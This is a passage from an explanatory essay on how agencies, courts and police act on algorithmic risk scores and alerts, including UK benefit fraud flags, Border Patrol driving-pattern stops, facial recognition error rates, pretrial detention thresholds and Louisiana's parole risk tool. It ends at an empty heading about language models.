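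Eckerd Connects recommended that experienced staff use the scores to review cases, and that front-line caseworkers not use them. Reviewing a file does a family little harm, but a caseworker who believed that a child had a 100 percent chance of death or serious injury could hardly justify leaving that child at home. In December 2017 Illinois decided to end the $366,000 program, which the agency's director, Beverly Walker, said "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017).

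### Benefit fraud flags in the UK

British agencies use flags to look for fraud and error in benefit payments. A false alarm can stop a family's income, though it doesn't threaten to separate the family.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) introduced an algorithm for Housing Benefit, which helps people pay their rent, after a pilot in which two of every three "high risk" claims had the wrong payment. The algorithm performed much worse in real use, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The campaign group estimated that about £4.4 million had been spent on pointless checks, or roughly £22 for each person wrongly flagged. Claimants also had to go through an intrusive review.

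Even a small error rate affects many people when an agency scores everyone who applies. The DWP's model for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, profiled about a million people in one year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. If such a model flagged just 1 percent of honest applicants, it would wrongly flag nearly 10,000 people.

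The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) expected to find errors in about 30 percent of the Universal Credit claims it reviewed under one program, according to *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, an article from the charity Child Poverty Action Group. About seven in ten of the people reviewed would therefore have correct claims. Reviewing them may be acceptable if the review is short and payments continue.

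The DWP sometimes suspends payments. Stevens's *Risky business* describes a parliamentary debate in January 2022 about another DWP team, which dealt with claimants flagged as a high fraud risk. Kate Osamor, an MP, said that 29 constituents had contacted her after the department suspended their Universal Credit for up to 11 months, with little explanation beyond a suspicion of fraud. The debate didn't establish how many of the 29 were innocent.

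In a recent example, the tax agency, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had the names of Child Benefit claimants matched against airline passenger data to find those who had moved abroad. About 6.9 million families receive the benefit. The check was a data match rather than a risk score, but it produces a flag in the same way.

The flag worked well at first. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a pilot with a random sample of 200,000 claimants. After initial checks, HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 of them and judged 61 percent of those ineligible, which is about 2,230 people, or 1 in 90 of the sample. If the pilot found at least half of the claimants who had moved abroad, its flag had a likelihood ratio of around 70 or more, compared with 2 to 6 for the court tools. Travel records are direct evidence of where someone has gone, so the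 flag did not have to forecast behaviour as the court tools do.

HMRC took this result as support for stopping payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. It then weakened the checks that had helped make the flag reliable. In the pilot, experienced staff had first checked payroll records and dropped anyone who still seemed to be working in the UK. For the full program, HMRC had to use temporary staff, so it moved this check to the end of the process. The matching also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the program had begun.

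Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By late July 2026 it had confirmed about 14,400 of them as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). About 61 percent of the closed cases were false alarms. Staff later ran a simpler version of the payroll check and automatically restored 5,327 payments.

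The true share of false alarms is uncertain. HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so it may have cleared some who had left the country. It also ended payments to people who didn't reply, so some of those it counted as ineligible may have been eligible.

The flag was also wrong more often in Northern Ireland than in the UK as a whole. Of the 826 claimants flagged there, 744, or 90 percent, were eligible. Someone could fly out of Northern Ireland, return through the Republic of Ireland and cross the land border, and the flight data would show only the departure. A caseworker who knew only the UK-wide results would have greatly overestimated the chance that a flagged claimant in Northern Ireland had moved abroad.

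Eligible claimants lost their payments while they tried to prove that they lived in the UK, though HMRC had expected them to face a "small additional administrational burden." At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children would lose about £45 a week. For trips to most European countries, HMRC sent claimants a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. It had cleared about three-quarters of the eligible families by mid-November, but 7 percent were still waiting at the end of December. HMRC later paid the missing money, and by April 2026 it had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63 each.

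The National Audit Office reports that HMRC restarted the program in March 2026 with the payroll check once again as the first step, and that claimants now get a month to prove their eligibility before their payments stop. In slightly more than half of the roughly 650 new cases closed by late July, the claimant was eligible and the flag was still a false alarm. But a family that replies in time now has to fill in a form and keeps its payments while HMRC checks.

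## How police act on scores and alerts

A police officer often has only minutes or seconds to act on an alert before the person drives or walks away, so the person may get no warning. Benefits claimants flagged by HMRC, by contrast, now get a month to reply. The officer also tends to know less than a judge or caseworker. Many police systems send an alert, such as a license plate number or a matching photograph, without showing how often such alerts are right. If the alert is wrong, the officer lets the person go, and often nobody counts the mistake.

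### From a license plate to a roadside search

The US Border Patrol picks out vehicles by where they have been. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, pieced together how the program works from court records, police messages and interviews with eight former officials:

1. Cameras, some of them hidden in traffic barrels, photograph license plates. Software reads each plate and stores it with the location.
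2. An algorithm looks for unusual routes. Tau and Burke couldn't establish exactly what it counts as unusual.
3. An agent inspects the flagged vehicle's movements and may send a tip to local police, sometimes through a WhatsApp group.
4. A local officer finds a traffic violation, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener, and pulls the driver over.
5. The officer questions the driver about the trip and often searches the vehicle.

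Police call these "whisper stops" because the driver hears only about the traffic violation. In 2022 Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight at a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, and went to a business meeting with a colleague. On his way home, sheriff's deputies stopped him at the Border Patrol's request, held him at the roadside for more than an hour, and searched his car but found nothing. It isn't clear whether the algorithm or an agent first noticed his trip.

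A search that finds nothing illegal can still lead to an arrest. In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone, after the Border Patrol suggested that his truck might contain contraband. Police found none, but he had thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers, and the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. Prosecutors never charged him. The employer estimates that clearing his name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000 in legal fees.

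Insiders disagree widely about how often these flags are right. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the program found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful case based on license plate patterns alone. After the search of Schott turned up nothing, Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped him, said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens."

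Bayes' rule gives some idea of which claim is more believable. Suppose 1 in 1,000 vehicles on a border highway carries contraband, an invented figure. The flag and anything officers notice at the roadside would together need a likelihood ratio of about 5,700 for 85 percent of searches to succeed, and about 111 for 10 percent to succeed. Even 111 is far higher than the 2 to 6 that Pollanen estimates for court tools. Babb's remark is therefore compatible with fairly strong evidence, even though officers would search nine innocent drivers for each one carrying contraband. The 85 percent may cover only vehicles that agents already had other reasons to suspect.

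Nobody can use public records to calculate what share of flags are false alarms. Drivers rarely learn that a flag led to the stop. Babb testified that his reports use the phrase "subsequent to prior knowledge" for such tips. Former officials say the Border Patrol has proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about its hidden cameras.

Reporting from 2026 suggests that these stops are continuing and now draw on more than driving data. *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) relays the American Civil Liberties Union's account of Grace Knowles, whom an officer stopped on a road trip from Louisiana toward Florida. He first said she had spent too long in the left lane, and later that a scan of her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns." The news site 404 Media reported in September that Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence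 Targeting Teams also use people's financial activity to choose whom police should stop.

*DHS Border Patrol Teams Used Financial Data to Flag Drivers* (Davis, 2026) reports that that program came to light through a case in Montana. Police stopped a driver and charged him with drunk driving. He later faced a marijuana-distribution charge after an analyst flagged patterns allegedly linked to drug trafficking. US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, declined to explain what financial data it uses. If the agency publishes a success rate, it will need to say whether a drunk-driving charge counts as a success for a drug-trafficking flag.

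### Two denominators for facial recognition

Police publish much better figures for live facial recognition. Cameras scan the faces of people walking past, and software compares them with photographs on a watchlist. If a face is similar enough to a photograph, nearby officers get an alert.

London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.5 million faces in 2025. The force reports 12 false alerts for that year in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that 0.56 percent of alerts were false, which implies about 2,140 alerts. The table compares these figures with two 2026 trials, one by police in Western Australia and one by the British Transport Police at London stations.

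| Police force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police | 3.5 million | About 2,140 | 12 | 0.0003% | 0.56% |
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

The British Transport Police had the lowest rate of false alerts per face scanned but the highest share of alerts that were false. The rate per face is always tiny because the denominator includes everyone who walked past. An officer responding to an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false.

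Police and their critics each cite the error rate that helps their case. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) advertises an "exceptionally low" false alert rate of 0.0003 percent of faces scanned. Western Australia's police likewise gave their error rate as 0.00065 percent, and Civil Liberties Australia disputed the calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) compares that rate with the share of alerts that were wrong, which was 3.08 percent.

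Campaigners judge the facial recognition trial at London stations by the number of alerts. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) called the results "laughable" when the police had scanned 330,000 faces. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that by late September the police had scanned more than 500,000 faces, with still only one false match and no arrests from facial recognition. The police told Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, that they had deliberately set a high threshold to avoid misidentifying people.

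The difference between the two London forces comes mostly from the correct alerts. The Metropolitan Police had about 61 correct alerts per 100,000 faces. At that rate, the transport police's station cameras would have produced around 300, but they produced none. One likely reason is that the transport police's watchlist covered only serious offenses. During the same operations, officers arrested four people wanted by other forces without help from the cameras. The high threshold may also have caused the software to miss people on the list.

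Only a small share of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition alerts are false, even though wanted people are rare in a crowd. The same arithmetic applies as for violence flags, but the false positive rate is much lower because recognizing a face is much easier than predicting an assault. Even if the cameras recognized only half the listed people who walked past, an alert would have a likelihood ratio of roughly 150,000.

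In 2020, 87.5 percent of the force's alerts were false, according to South West Londoner. The share is now below 1 percent, so the force could quote either figure to its advantage, and its critics have switched to a different count.

Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people flagged in London weren't wanted for arrest. This is consistent with the 2025 figures, in which about 2,140 alerts led to 1,010 arrests. Watchlists also include people such as registered sex offenders, whom police may stop to check that they are obeying court-imposed conditions. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach. If the cameras prompted all 30 stops, every alert identified the right person, but 27 of the 30 people stopped had done nothing wrong. For every 100 alerts, a force should therefore report how many identified the right person,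 how many led to an arrest, and how many led officers to stop someone who had done nothing wrong.

The totals can also hide differences between groups. Eight of the ten people whom the system falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. According to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If half were, chance would produce eight or more black people among ten false alerts about one time in 20. If 30 percent were, the figure would be about one time in 600.

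### A similarity score is not a probability

The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and officers could easily mistake a score of 0.6 for a 60 percent chance that they have the right person. The score measures only how alike two images are. The chance that the alert is right also depends on how many listed people are in the crowd.

The UK's National Physical Laboratory independently tested the Metropolitan Police's software in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). With an alert threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000 images, the software recognized 89 percent of the volunteers on the watchlist who walked past and wrongly flagged about 1 in 6,000 other people. At that rate, there would be about 17 false alerts in a crowd of 100,000.

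If 100 people from the watchlist were in that crowd, the software would flag 89 of them, and 84 percent of the alerts would be right. If only five were there, the software would flag four or five at the same threshold, and about 21 percent of the alerts would be right. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because the software compares each passerby with more faces. In the laboratory's test, a list of 1,000 images produced a tenth as many false alerts as the list of 10,000. A stricter threshold eliminated them, which may help explain why the Metropolitan Police now has so few false alerts.

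US immigration officers have a score that is even easier to misread. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes ELITE, a Palantir tool that maps possible deportation targets and gives each location an "address confidence" score. Testifying about a raid based on one of the tool's leads, an officer said it shows "what's the likelihood of them actually being there." He didn't know what data its recommendations were based on. Without a record of how often officers find the person at addresses with a given score, nobody can say whether a score of 90 means the person will be there 90 times in 100.

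### Chicago's list of people at risk

Some police forces have also scored people on their risk of future violence. In 2013 Chicago's police tried the Strategic Subject List, which named the 426 people a model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence. Local commanders received the names and were supposed to intervene before anyone was shot.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put into Practice*, compared people on the list with similar people who weren't. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. Commanders had little guidance on what else to do with it.

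The list also shows that a high relative risk can still be a low absolute risk. Over about a year, three of the 426 people on it were killed, as were 402 people in Chicago who were not on it. In a city of 2.7 million, the people listed were therefore killed at nearly 50 times the average rate, although a ratio based on three deaths is very uncertain. Their absolute risk was about 0.7%. An officer who heard only "50 times the risk" would have had good reason to offer help to someone on the list, but no evidence that the person had committed a crime. Chicago expanded the scoring to many more people before abandoning it in 2019.

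### What reasonable suspicion asks of an alert

A US police officer generally needs reasonable suspicion of a crime to stop someone briefly. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court required "specific and articulable facts" rather than a hunch. An officer who knows only that a computer flagged a car can't explain what was suspicious about it. If the screen shows the car's route, the officer can describe it, but a court may still not find a trip to the border and back suspicious.

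*Florida v. J.L.* (2000) held that an anonymous phone tip must be reliable about the crime as well as about who the person is, which is a useful test for alerts. The caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun. Police searched a young man who matched the description and found a gun. The Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because officers had no reason to think that the caller knew about the gun.

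A facial recognition alert for someone with an arrest warrant can meet that standard if the match is accurate, because a judge has already examined the evidence of the crime. A flag for a driving pattern may accurately record where the car went without being a reliable sign of smuggling. To show that such flags are reliable, the Border Patrol would have to publish how often searches based on them find contraband, counting all the searches that find nothing.

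In practice, police rarely need the flag to meet this test. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a traffic stop is lawful if the officer has seen a traffic violation, whatever the officer's real motive. Babb said in his deposition that there are "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for" in Texas. The officer needs a further reason only to hold the driver longer than the traffic matter takes (*Rodriguez v. United States*, 2015) or to search without consent. If the driver agrees to a search, as Gutierrez Lugo did, the officer needs no further reason to conduct it.

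Laperruque argues that AI output alone should not justify a stop, search or arrest. He calls suspicion created this way "synthetic suspicion" and fears that it will replace evidence and investigation. He points out that false facial recognition matches have put people in jail for months, and that police often hide the software's role, so defendants can't challenge it and judges can't examine it. One Chicago police training slide told officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence."

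The argument about accountability applies even to an accurate tool, but the argument about accuracy is weaker for some alerts than for others. A match to a wanted person that is right 99 times in 100 is better evidence than many witnesses can give. A flat ban would treat that match the same as a driving-pattern flag whose accuracy nobody outside the agency knows. But requiring police to confirm identity before an arrest would add little work for them, and British forces say they already do this.

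### How well the human check works

Police forces generally answer that an alert only prompts a person to look more closely. The Metropolitan Police says that trained officers review every alert, and the British Transport Police says that officers do so before they approach anyone. US Customs and Border Protection does not discuss how its program operates, but says that a "multi-layered policy framework" and constitutional protections govern its license plate readers.

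There is little evidence on how many mistakes officers catch when they check alerts. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, observed six early deployments that produced 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and decided to act on the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and stopped the remaining 22. Their review prevented some needless stops, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped (64%) had been misidentified.

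The newer systems make far fewer mistakes, but officers still don't catch all of them. Of the ten people falsely flagged in London in the year to September 2025, officers spoke to six, each for less than five minutes, didn't stop the other four, and arrested none. In Western Australia, the police commissioner said that all nine false alerts led to an interaction with the person, but none led to an arrest. But officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after an earlier false match in London. He challenged the force's use of the technology in court and lost.

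The checks seem less dependable when investigators search for a face after a crime. British police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, or made too few further enquiries before acting on it. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

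*AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the arrest of Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Facial recognition software had linked her to the crime. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time, but she spent five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. The software's maker had said that police must corroborate a match independently. The investigators had weeks to do this, far longer than an officer beside a camera van has.

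Checking an alert helps only if the officers learn the result. On October 20, 2025, a gun-detection system made by Omnilert flagged a student's bag of chips as a firearm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's security staff canceled the alert after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal, who didn't realize it had been canceled, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered 16-year-old Taki Allen to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him. Omnilert said that the process had worked as intended.

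The district should have been able to prevent this, because staff had already settled the question by looking at the image before the police arrived. Notice of a cancellation needs to go to everyone who received the original alert, and it should stop the police response automatically unless someone has new information.

A driving-pattern flag is harder to check. An agent can confirm that the car took an odd route, but often can't find out what is inside without stopping and searching it. The agent must then decide whether to use coercion before knowing whether the flag was right. The agent may also read ordinary behavior as confirmation, since drivers can easily seem nervous when asked unexpected questions about a trip.

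Few controlled studies have tested how officers read scores. There seems to be no published trial that randomly varied whether patrol officers saw a score, or whether they saw a bare alert, a label or a rate such as "1 in 10 searches after this alert finds contraband." The randomized trials in Dane County and Utah tested judges, and the Chicago study measured what happened to people on a list, not what officers understood by it. So nobody knows whether printing the share of false alarms on an alert would make an officer less likely to search a car or draw a gun.

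The closest experiment, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), showed participants a passport photograph and a list of similar faces chosen by software. They had to decide whether the same person was on the list, and were wrong more than half the time for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did better by about 20 percentage points. The task was harder than comparing one alert with a person who is present, but the results suggest that police can't rely on daily experience alone to make officers good at catching false matches.

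## How likely harm must be before coercion is justified

A judge who reads "11 in 100" correctly still has to decide whether that is enough to lock someone up, which requires a threshold, a probability above which the judge will act. A "high risk" label already includes one, because someone chose the score at which the label begins, but the judge usually can't see what probability that person had in mind.

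People whom a pretrial risk tool flags as dangerous can have a low chance of being arrested again. *Dangerous Defendants* (Mayson, 2018) reports figures for three US tools. People in the top group on the federal tool had a 10 percent chance of a new arrest of any kind before trial. People rated "high risk" on Florida's tool had a 16 percent chance of a new arrest within six months. People with the Public Safety Assessment's violence flag had about an 8 percent chance of a violent arrest within six months.

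Officials who don't use a tool still have to choose a threshold. Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022) quotes a 2003 paper on judges' decision thresholds by John Monahan and Eric Silver. Monahan and Silver observed that clinicians' risk assessments had long contained an implicit threshold, and that statistical prediction only made the need for one apparent.

### Working out a threshold

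Let p be the chance that a person will do the harm if nobody intervenes. Let B be the benefit of coercing someone who would do it, and C the cost of coercing someone who wouldn't. Coercion does more good than harm, on average, when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives the threshold, p*:

p* = C/(C + B)

If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If B is nine times C, the threshold is 10 percent. A measure that prevents only half the harm has half the benefit, so the harm must be more likely before the measure is justified.

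| Benefit (B) compared with cost (C) | Threshold | Threshold if only half the harm is prevented | Is an 11% risk enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 67% | No |
| 9 times | 10% | 18% | Only if coercion prevents about 90% of the harm or more |
| 19 times | 5% | 9.5% | Yes, in both cases |

The formula can also be used to work out how large B must be, relative to C, to justify an existing practice. In the 1,000-person example, 12 of the 109 people with a violence flag have a violent rearrest and 97 don't. Detaining all 109 is worthwhile only if B is at least 97/12 times C, or about eight times. A judge who routinely detains people because of the flag is acting as if B were that large, perhaps without having considered it.

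According to Mayson, New Jersey's 2017 bail reform allowed judges to detain someone on the tool's recommendation alone. If the defendants flagged in New Jersey had the 8 percent risk of arrest for a violent crime mentioned above, detaining them because of that risk would make sense only if B was more than ten times C.

Another difficulty is that the 11 percent is an average. People just above the cutoff will usually have a lower risk than people far above it. A court with a threshold of 10 percent might therefore be right to detain some flagged people and release others, but a yes-or-no flag doesn't distinguish between them.

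### What jail costs and what crime costs

Mayson compares the dollar cost of detention with the dollar cost of the crime it prevents. Suppose a state detains ten people who each have a 10 percent chance of committing an aggravated assault before trial. Published estimates put the cost of detention at $40,300 per person, or $403,000 for all ten. Detaining them would prevent, on average, one assault, which would have cost an estimated $119,812. Detention would break even only if each person had a 33.6 percent chance of committing the assault, about three times the risk in the example.

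This calculation includes the cost of detention for all ten people, even the one who would have committed the assault, because all ten are legally innocent. B is therefore the cost of the assault minus the cost of detention, and the formula reduces to the cost of detention divided by the cost of the assault. If detention prevented only half the assaults, the threshold would double to 67 percent.

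The 33.6 percent threshold is unreliable because estimates of what an assault costs, as Mayson reports them, run from about $15,000 to $161,000. The highest estimate would lower the threshold to 25 percent. With the lowest, no probability of assault would be high enough to justify jail, because jail would cost more than the assault. The estimated value of a defendant's freedom is probably too low, since researchers inferred it from what defendants paid for bail, and many had little money.

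Stevenson and Mayson compared the harms of jail and crime without using dollar values. They asked people to imagine experiencing both and say, for example, whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be robbed. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault.

If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, a court can justify the month only if it is certain to prevent one. A shorter stay can be justified at a lower probability. In *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* (The Appeal, 2021), Stevenson and Mayson wrote that two weeks might be justified for someone with a 50 percent chance of committing a serious assault in that time. Even in the highest-risk group on COMPAS, only 2.5 percent of people were rearrested for a violent offense within a month, so a court would have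 to hold forty of them for a month each to prevent one violent offense. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people whose detention is justified.

That conclusion depends on which crimes the tool predicts. Someone who thinks a killing is fifty times as bad as a month in jail should accept detaining a person for a month if there is a 2 percent risk that the person would kill someone in that month. A "violent rearrest" can be for anything from a minor assault to a murder, so a single risk threshold will be too high for some of these crimes and too low for others.

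Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, which Stevenson and Mayson wrote with two researchers who had independently developed the same survey method, acknowledges that the method leaves out harm to the wider community and that people may not accurately imagine jail or a crime. But people who had experienced jail, crime or both gave much the same answers as everyone else.

Many readers will object more to the idea that an accused person's suffering counts as much as a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson derive this idea from the ban on punishing people before trial, but admit that the opposite intuition is strong. If both count equally, an 11 percent risk justifies detention only if the average offense prevented is about nine times as bad as the detention. Even if the accused person's suffering counts half as much, the offense has to be more than four times as bad.

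Mayson imagines a state motor vehicle office that runs a tool on its visitors' records and sends anyone with at least a 16 percent chance of arrest in the next six months to short-term detention. Most people would find this outrageous, although 16 percent is what "high risk" meant in Florida's courts. Mayson argues that an arrest doesn't give the state a stronger justification for detaining someone for general dangerousness than it has for detaining anyone else with the same risk. Finding and arresting someone would add about $900 to the cost of detention, which would raise the risk needed to justify it only from 33.6 to 34.4 percent.

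Mayson proposes that severe restraints should require a "substantial" likelihood of serious violent crime within six months, and asks whether that means 5, 30 or 60 percent, but doesn't choose a number. When Mayson wrote, no statute on preventive restraint specified a required probability.

### Legal standards as percentages

Judges have put numbers on other legal standards. McCauliff's *Burdens of Proof* (1982) reports the percentage of certainty that federal judges said each standard requires. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) describes a similar survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state courts.

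| Standard | Federal judges, 1981 | Mostly state judges, 2007–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 30% | 42% |
| Probable cause | 45% | 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55% | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75% | 73% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90% | 90% |

An 11 percent risk is below all of these, even the reasonable suspicion that police need for a brief stop. Respondents to the later survey also put a number on "substantial probability," which is close to Mayson's wording. Their average answer was 55 percent, but the standard deviation was 18 percentage points, so a law that used the phrase without a number would give each judge a lot of discretion over how high the probability must be.

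A standard of proof sets how sure a court must be that a fact is true, whereas a risk threshold sets how likely harm must be to justify coercion. In a detention hearing, the fact to be proved can itself be a risk. A judge might have clear and convincing evidence, from a study of thousands of local cases, that a defendant's risk of violent rearrest is 11 percent, but still not know whether that risk is high enough to justify detention.

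Fulton County's 29 percent rate for its highest violence score comes from only seven people, so a judge couldn't be confident that the true risk was even above 10 percent. A detention law therefore needs to specify, in numbers or words, both how high the risk must be and how sure the judge must be of it.

A risk threshold should also vary with the stakes, unlike a standard of proof, which applies to a whole class of cases and is the same for a theft as for a murder. Under the threshold formula, a court needs a higher probability of harm to justify coercion that would prevent a theft than to justify the same coercion to prevent a murder. It also needs a higher probability to justify six months in jail than a curfew.

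Many judges dislike percentages altogether. Some who wrote to McCauliff instead of filling in the survey said that burdens of proof call for qualitative judgments, or that judges do not think in percentages.

The legal standards are still relevant because courts choose them by weighing the same two kinds of error. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the US Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state could permanently end parents' rights. As McCauliff explains, the Court thought that wrongly ending those rights would be worse than wrongly preserving them, which would leave the child in care but still able to be adopted later. Under the threshold formula, a 75 percent threshold means that C is three times B. Someone who wants to detain people at 11 percent should be able to explain why the ratio of C to B is so much lower in that case.

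### What people treat as enough

People don't give stable answers when asked how likely harm must be to justify coercion. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan gave 191 young adults, mostly students, 32 descriptions of people with a mental illness. Participants estimated each person's chance of harming someone within three years and said whether that person should be forced into a hospital if they refused to go.

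Half the participants marked their estimates on a scale from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The other half used a scale that had many small values, such as 1 in 1,000 and 2 percent, and ended at "greater than 40%." Among people whose answers showed a clear threshold for coercion, the median threshold was 60 percent on the first scale and 20 percent on the second. Both medians were about three-fifths of the way along their scales, as if participants had marked a position without regard to the number there.

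The researchers then gave eight of the descriptions to 137 forensic clinicians, mostly psychologists. The table shows how often the clinicians chose coercion after giving the same estimate on each scale.

| Clinician's estimate of the risk | Chose coercion, 0–100% scale | Chose coercion, scale with small values |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 20% | 6% | 55% |
| 30% | 19% | 70% |
| 40% | 15% | 49% |

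The clinicians chose coercion in about 35 percent of cases on either scale. Since the scale changed their probability estimates but not their decisions, they were probably relying on the description of the patient rather than their estimates. They sometimes chose coercion even when they put the risk to others at zero, perhaps because they thought patients might harm themselves.

An agency therefore can't find the right threshold by asking experienced staff what percentage they use. It also can't assume that officials given an accurate percentage will apply a consistent threshold. But these participants came up with their own estimates, and people might take a measured rate on a court report more literally.

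### Whether a group's rate can justify coercing one person

Some people object that no threshold can be right, because a group's rate can't justify coercing an individual. The 11 percent describes 109 people, and the flag doesn't show whether this defendant is one of the 12 or one of the 97. Courts often insist on evidence about the person. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), quoted in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, the Supreme Court said that a belief in guilt must be "particularized" to the person police search or seize.

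The usual reply is that all evidence about individuals relies on generalizations. In a robbery case from Washington, D.C., described in the same article, the only evidence against a boy was that the victim had picked him out of a set of photographs about a month after the robbery. She put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. Her testimony was about him alone, but its weight depends on how often witnesses in her position are right. The appeals court overturned the finding of guilt, partly because judges in an earlier survey had said that "beyond a reasonable doubt" requires more certainty than that.

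A psychiatrist who interviews a patient for hours also relies on how similar patients have behaved. If courts refused to use group rates, they would still rely on generalizations, but ones that nobody had measured.

This reply is convincing about prediction, but the witness still differs from the score. She would have been less likely to pick out this boy if someone else had robbed her, whereas the defendant's risk score is the same whether or not he goes on to offend. This difference is a good reason to demand more than statistics before punishing someone for a past crime. For a future crime, the nearest equivalent to her testimony is evidence of a specific threat or plan, which a judge can reasonably treat as stronger than a score.

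Another objection, made by some of the scholars Mayson discusses, is that detaining responsible adults for what they might choose to do fails to treat them as autonomous people. This would rule out detaining them whether their risk is 11 percent or 90 percent, and whether the estimate comes from a judge's hunch or a score. The objection is therefore to preventive detention itself, which US law permits in many forms and Mayson accepts above some level of risk.

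### Louisiana's parole rule

Louisiana uses a computerized risk score to bar many prisoners from parole automatically. A 2024 overhaul abolished parole for new cases from August of that year. People already in prison can still be considered, but WRKF (2026) reports that the score must rate them as low risk and that they now need three years without a disciplinary offense instead of one. The score leaves out their efforts to rehabilitate themselves. According to ProPublica, no other state uses risk scores this way.

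Louisiana's parole statute, *RS 15:574.2*, lists a "low-risk level designation" from a validated tool among its conditions. This wording seems to be older than the overhaul, because a 2024 bill, *SB No. 5*, only changed the condition's letter in the list. The condition doesn't specify a probability, event or time period, so whoever sets the tool's boundary between "low" and "moderate" sets the risk threshold for parole.

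WWNO's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk.’* (2025), a report by ProPublica and Verite News, describes how that rating made Calvin Alexander ineligible for parole. The tool, called TIGER, gives significant weight to past parole violations, and ProPublica reports that Alexander had once broken parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. The parole board can't consider whether Alexander, now 70 and nearly blind, is still dangerous, because his case doesn't reach it.

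Louisiana developed the TIGER risk score as part of a federal effort to help states reduce their prison populations, and it has helped people get out. In 2021, Louisiana State University described how Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years, partly because TIGER rated him low risk.

The parole board held 1,785 hearings in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 and 714 in the two years after. ProPublica attributes the drop to all the changes together, so how much the score contributed is unknown.

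A court has already convicted and sentenced prisoners seeking parole, so the state can fairly give less weight to the harm of keeping them in prison than to the harm of detaining someone before trial. But prisoners with the label are also refused a hearing. A hearing costs little, releases nobody by itself, and lets the board learn what the score leaves out, so refusing a hearing should require a much higher risk than refusing release.

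## When a language model explains the risk

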